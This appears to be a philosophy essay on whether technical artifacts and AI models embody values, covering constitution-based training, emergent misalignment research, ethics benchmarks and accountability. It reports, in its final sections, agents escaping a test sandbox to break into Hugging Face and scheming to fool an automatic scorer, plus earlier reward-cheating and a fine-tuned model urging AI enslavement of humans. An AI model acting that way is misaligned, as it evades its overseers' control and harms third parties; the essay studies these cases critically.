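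Van de Poel still thinks that individual artifacts can embody values, and Johnson and Verdicchio do not. Much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by a value. For Johnson and Verdicchio, a value is whatever a person or group regards as important, so they naturally say that values stay in people. Van de Poel rejects this definition because people sometimes value things without good reason. For him, something is of value if there are reasons to value it, and an artifact embodies a value only if those reasons come from the artifact itself. If someone promises to give away a vase, the promise is a reason to look after the vase, but it doesn't make the vase any better. A dike that holds back the sea gives people a reason to maintain it, whether or not they have noticed. The two sides can therefore agree on all the facts about a dike and still disagree about whether it embodies safety.

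The advertising case raises a different problem for van de Poel. Nobody designed the auction to disadvantage women, so on his account the auction does not embody that disadvantage, however regularly it occurs. He discusses a similar example, a recommender system that unintentionally creates echo chambers. He argues that once designers know about such a harm, they eventually acquire a duty to design against it, and that a system they leave unchanged fails to embody the corresponding positive value. This is a sensible view of designers' duties, but it seems too generous as a view of artifacts, because a machine that reliably harms people should not be described more favorably just because its makers intended something else.

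### Klenk's alternative

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, objects to van de Poel's reliance on intentions because people usually cannot find out what a designer intended. He adds that if a machine's values depended on intentions, two physically identical machines might embody different values because their makers had different aims, and the value a designer gave a machine could not change when people found new uses for it.

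Klenk's own account uses the psychological concept of affordances, the actions an object makes possible for someone in a given setting. A chair affords sitting to an adult but perhaps not to a small child. Klenk holds that an artifact embodies a value if, under certain conditions, it gives people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. On this account, an assault rifle embodies a negative value because it lets people kill easily, even if nobody ever fires it.

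Johnson and Verdicchio like Klenk's emphasis on context but reject his claim that affordances are embedded in the artifact. A handle makes a knife easy to grip only for someone with a hand, so the affordance comes from the knife and the user together. Klenk agrees that affordances depend on both. When he says an artifact embodies an affordance, he means only that the artifact has it, as a key has the property of fitting a certain lock. The objection therefore seems to be mostly about the word "embedded".

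Their better objection is that attention to users can lead people to neglect everyone else. The users of the advertising system are employers who buy ads, but the system also affects women who never see the ads and so never use it. Klenk could answer that an ability's effects on other people are part of the reason to welcome or oppose it. But a list of what the system lets employers do might not prompt anyone to ask about those women.

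Klenk also handles the Iron Dome more easily than van de Poel does. He says explicitly that an artifact's value may change when circumstances change, because it then affords different things. He can therefore accept without absurdity that the Iron Dome protects Israelis less against the new tactics than it did against the old ones. But almost anything affords almost anything in some circumstances. Even a spoon could be used to kill someone. To avoid saying that spoons are bad, Klenk considers only normal circumstances, and he admits that what counts as normal depends on people's practical interests. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly say that this brings social judgment back into the account.

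### Redesign and re-coding

The advertising case partly supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view that redesign has to involve much more than re-coding. An advertiser who wants to reach equal numbers of men and women could run a separate campaign for each and bid more for the women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules, which refer to American employment discrimination law, did not allow job ads aimed at only one gender. A rule against discrimination prevented them from correcting an imbalance, and better auction code would not have changed the rule.

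But researchers have proposed remedies that don't require changing who does the household shopping. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms offer advertisers an option to distribute an ad equally across groups, which would be largely a matter of code once the legal issues were resolved. Other researchers have since worked on remedies too. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that, in some contexts, Google showed ads from a real campaign for small business owners disproportionately to users it had labelled as male. The study's researchers designed an intervention to reduce the skew.

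Johnson and Verdicchio would let the Iron Dome's programmers, when talking among themselves, call the lines of code that locate missiles "defending Israeli lives". But outsiders sometimes need to describe code by its purpose too. For example, a regulator who ordered a platform to offer equal distribution would have to say what the feature was for and check that it worked.

The European Union's AI Act also uses terms that are open to debate, such as "manipulation". But Johnson and Verdicchio observe that people sometimes settle what a value means by putting it into law, as they do with human life when they prohibit murder. Legislators could define manipulation in the same way, and engineers could build to that definition until the legislators revised it.

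## Models trained on written values, and who answers for the harm AI does

The ad auction, Tay and the Iron Dome are older kinds of system than the large language models that now answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers train some of these models on written statements of values, which looks very much like adding ethics to a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio wrote before the studies and the lawsuit discussed below, so we can only infer what their view implies about them.

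### How a document changes a model

Anthropic released a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes it as a bet that a model trained to reason about values will handle unanticipated situations better than one that only follows guardrails. *Claude's constitution* is written mainly for Claude to read, and it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts.

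A language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights, which change during training. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

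Suppose a user asks for help hiding a product's fault from customers. A model given the constitution could write several answers, then rank one that declines and suggests honest wording above one that complies. Further training would adjust the model's weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. After enough examples, the model should tend to answer this way even without being shown the document.

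Training a model on the constitution is a much harder case for Johnson and Verdicchio than a line of code that engineers have agreed to call "privacy". The label doesn't change the program, but the training is supposed to change what the model does across thousands of uses that nobody listed in advance.

### Whether training changes the artifact

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied how earlier Claude models behaved in real use. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgment, not only facts. A Claude model then identified the values in each conversation, counting as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence the response.

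They found 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, each appearing in a little under a quarter of the conversations. Other values depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the values users expressed in about 28 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

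This is good evidence that the models' conduct has a recognisable pattern, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from, because Huang and colleagues had no comparison group of models trained without written principles. They were also studying their own company's product, and they used another copy of it to do the sorting. The variation from one subject to another is what Johnson and Verdicchio would expect. In rare cases the models expressed values such as "dominance". The researchers put this down mostly to users who had tricked the model into ignoring its training, and trolls had manipulated Tay in a similar way.

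A better test would change the model and hold everything else fixed. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the same questions.

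The figure of 20 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that brought the effect out. But both models answered the same questions and were judged by the same standard. Only their weights differed, so the difference in conduct must come from the artifact. The same program runs both models. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that bias is not in the code may therefore be true of such models, but that would not support their argument, because the weights are as much a part of the artifact as the code is.

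Another experiment is more favourable to them. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the code to teach a computer security class. This model did not become hostile. Whether the code meant sabotage or a teaching aid depended on the social setting, as Johnson and Verdicchio would say. But the training text described that setting, and the description affected what the model became, so social meaning can evidently change an artifact when someone writes it down.

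The experiment shows that narrow training can make conduct worse across many subjects. Anthropic hopes for an equally broad improvement, but none of this proves that good values spread as easily as bad ones.

### People wrote the document

Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people are involved at every step. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, and Axios reports that they worked with outside experts in areas where AI poses higher risks. People also chose the training, what counts as a good result, and which models the document covers. Anthropic says it is for its mainline, general-access models, and that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A reader who knew only that "Claude has a constitution" would not know about that decision.

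All of this is true, and it answers anyone who thinks that the model is the author of its values or that its makers are no longer responsible for it. But it does not show that the values, or whatever one calls the result of the training, stay outside the machine. Tuning a piano is similar. People decide what counts as being in tune, and that standard has changed over time. A tuner applies the standard and listeners judge the result, but the tuning physically changes the piano's strings. The reply moves the discussion from what the model is like to who made it that way, and both are worth discussing.

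Johnson and Verdicchio could insist that "honest" is a human description of the model, just as "in tune" is a human description of the strings. That would repeat their 2024 point about how engineers talk, but the change in the model would be just as real.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes a similar position in an analysis written before the EU adopted its AI Act, but adds a prediction. It holds that human ethical parameters stop being ethical once someone translates them into mathematics, and that a machine can at best imitate ethical decision-making, an imitation that could fail the first time it meets something unexpected. The first claim is hard to test. The second is more useful, and *Emergent Misalignment* gives it some support, since training on a few thousand examples of bad code undid much of GPT-4o's good behaviour. But that failure came from further training, not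 from an unexpected question.

### Whether anyone can measure how ethical a model is

If people must judge the output, they need a way to do so. AI researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which combine a set of test items with an agreed scoring method. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

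LaCroix and Luccioni mainly criticize the use of moral dilemmas as test items. In one familiar pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the first case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would act in both cases because five deaths are worse than one. A Kantian would refuse to push the man because this treats a person merely as a means. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man. Philosophers invented such cases to expose tensions between theories and intuitions, so a test that marks one answer as correct misuses them. Marking one answer as correct also presupposes that moral questions have objectively correct answers, which LaCroix and Luccioni think AI researchers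 are rarely entitled to assume.

Johnson and Verdicchio recommend talking about values instead. They argue that values are relative to someone, so anyone who reports that a model has good values has to say what those values are and whose they are. This is excellent advice for readers of a company's constitution.

The argument is convincing against a single score for ethics but less so against narrower tests, because people who disagree about trolley problems can still almost all agree that a chatbot should not recommend enslaving humanity. Betley and colleagues needed neither a theory of ethics nor a ranking of all possible models to show that their training had made GPT-4o worse. People still have to choose a test for one kind of conduct and decide how much it matters, but they can then use it to learn something about the model.

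### Accountability as a social practice

Measuring a model's conduct does not determine who should answer for it. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2021), Johnson objects that public debate about accountable algorithms concentrates on how opaque they are. On her account, accountability is a social practice that needs actors who must explain themselves, a forum that hears them, shared norms about what they owe, and sanctions for inadequate explanations. Its purpose is to limit the exercise of power. She concludes that accountability for algorithms does not yet fully exist and that people still have to build it.

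So a perfectly transparent program could still leave everyone unaccountable. Suppose a bank publishes every detail of the model it uses to reject loan applications, but no official has to hear complaints and no court will review them. An applicant could find out exactly why the bank refused her but have no one to appeal to.

Noorman and Verdicchio (2025) made algorithmic accountability the central topic of *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines*, their volume on Johnson's work, alongside moral agency, transparency, gender and ethics education. In their introduction, they say that humans must discuss, propose, negotiate and implement ethical ways to use computers, which includes attributing responsibility when something goes wrong. On this view, responsibility for an AI system is partly something that people arrange beforehand, for example by deciding who may halt a test before an accident happens.

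Organisations often fail to make such arrangements. Ruster reviews the literature in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) and names four common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, organisational culture, and modularity. Modularity here means thinking of a system as separate parts that pass along a supply chain, which makes it easy for each team to see the finished product as somebody else's concern.

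Ruster compares these barriers with four places to intervene in a system: its purpose, the rules and incentives that structure it, its processes, and the parameters of its algorithms. The barriers occur in all four, but technical remedies do not work in every place. For example, a toolkit that finds bias in a dataset does not help an employee who finds the bias but has no authority to delay the launch. The problem is older than AI. Ruster cites a study of large American firms from the 1994 Fortune 1000. Most had adopted inexpensive measures such as ethics codes, but the firms varied greatly in whether they put them into practice.

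Much of this supports Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to look at people and social arrangements. It also adds some of the detail their advice lacked, since a company can check whether its staff have the power to stop a project.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, worries about a different way of avoiding responsibility. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he coins "us-washing" for criticism of AI that makes humans look innocent. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal and feels purified. His example is a notice he saw taped to a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks people who order each other to smile should not be surprised that they have also built chatbots that commiserate on command. He also warns against blaming only greedy producers, because consumers wanted this kind of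 service long before chatbots.

Harcourt is right that a bad machine usually reflects something bad in the people who made or wanted it. But his "we" includes a great many people. Johnson's kind of accountability requires knowing who should explain what to whom, which is hard to say if everyone who has enjoyed a smile at the checkout shares the blame for chatbots. The public may bear some responsibility for what it wants without being responsible for how a particular company tests its software.

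### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred "Does", a customary placeholder for defendants the plaintiff may identify later. It does not name any individual engineer or executive, or any of the agents.

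The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

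California's suit against OpenAI is a clear rejection of what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness. It also fits Johnson's account of accountability as a practice, with a company as the actor, a court as the forum, and state law as the norm. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that one claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and that the state wants civil penalties. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports another claim, that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

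OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the incident and to stronger safeguards. His first point is a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because if every lab had identified it, OpenAI could presumably have foreseen it. It may be a reason to regulate the other companies as well.

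In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had called the break-in a "warning shot", evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Unlike the cheating at Volkswagen, the attack seems to be something that nobody at OpenAI wanted. This is compatible with California's case, because people can be answerable for a danger they should have foreseen even if, as with a landmine, nobody directs it at the moment it does harm.

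OpenAI traces the incident partly to its own organisation. An internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not learn how significant they were. Monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere was not running on these tests. The company has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. Johnson and Verdicchio recommend this kind of change, which concerns the responsibilities of the people around the machine.

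But OpenAI also found causes in the model. During training, agents had cheated on their tasks in increasingly complex ways, and training had reinforced the habit. So OpenAI is also changing the training to reward models that report an impossible task or stop safely. In a test devised after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. That is striking evidence that the same model can behave very differently in different surroundings. Yet those surroundings were mostly software, which engineers can change without changing anyone's culture.

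Outside investigators therefore had good reason to study the agents as well as the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many people had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but the agents already had a way to produce those answers. A company that responded only by securing the answers would have left the main motive in place. Interviews with managers could not have revealed this motive, because no manager had planned the attack.

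OpenAI reports that some agents declined to join, and that one described the activity as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Johnson would deny that this agent had a conscience or that the others had guilty intentions. She can do so consistently, much as an air-crash investigator can study a cracked wing without blaming it. But the investigator can explain the crack without giving the wing goals, while Wijk and colleagues could hardly have described the attack without talking about the agents' goals and reasons, whatever those ultimately are. An account that mentioned only human decisions would have left out why the agents chose Hugging Face.

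The investigators could not determine whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, says its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information, though they report that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. California complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state can use its lawsuit to ask a judge for the rest.
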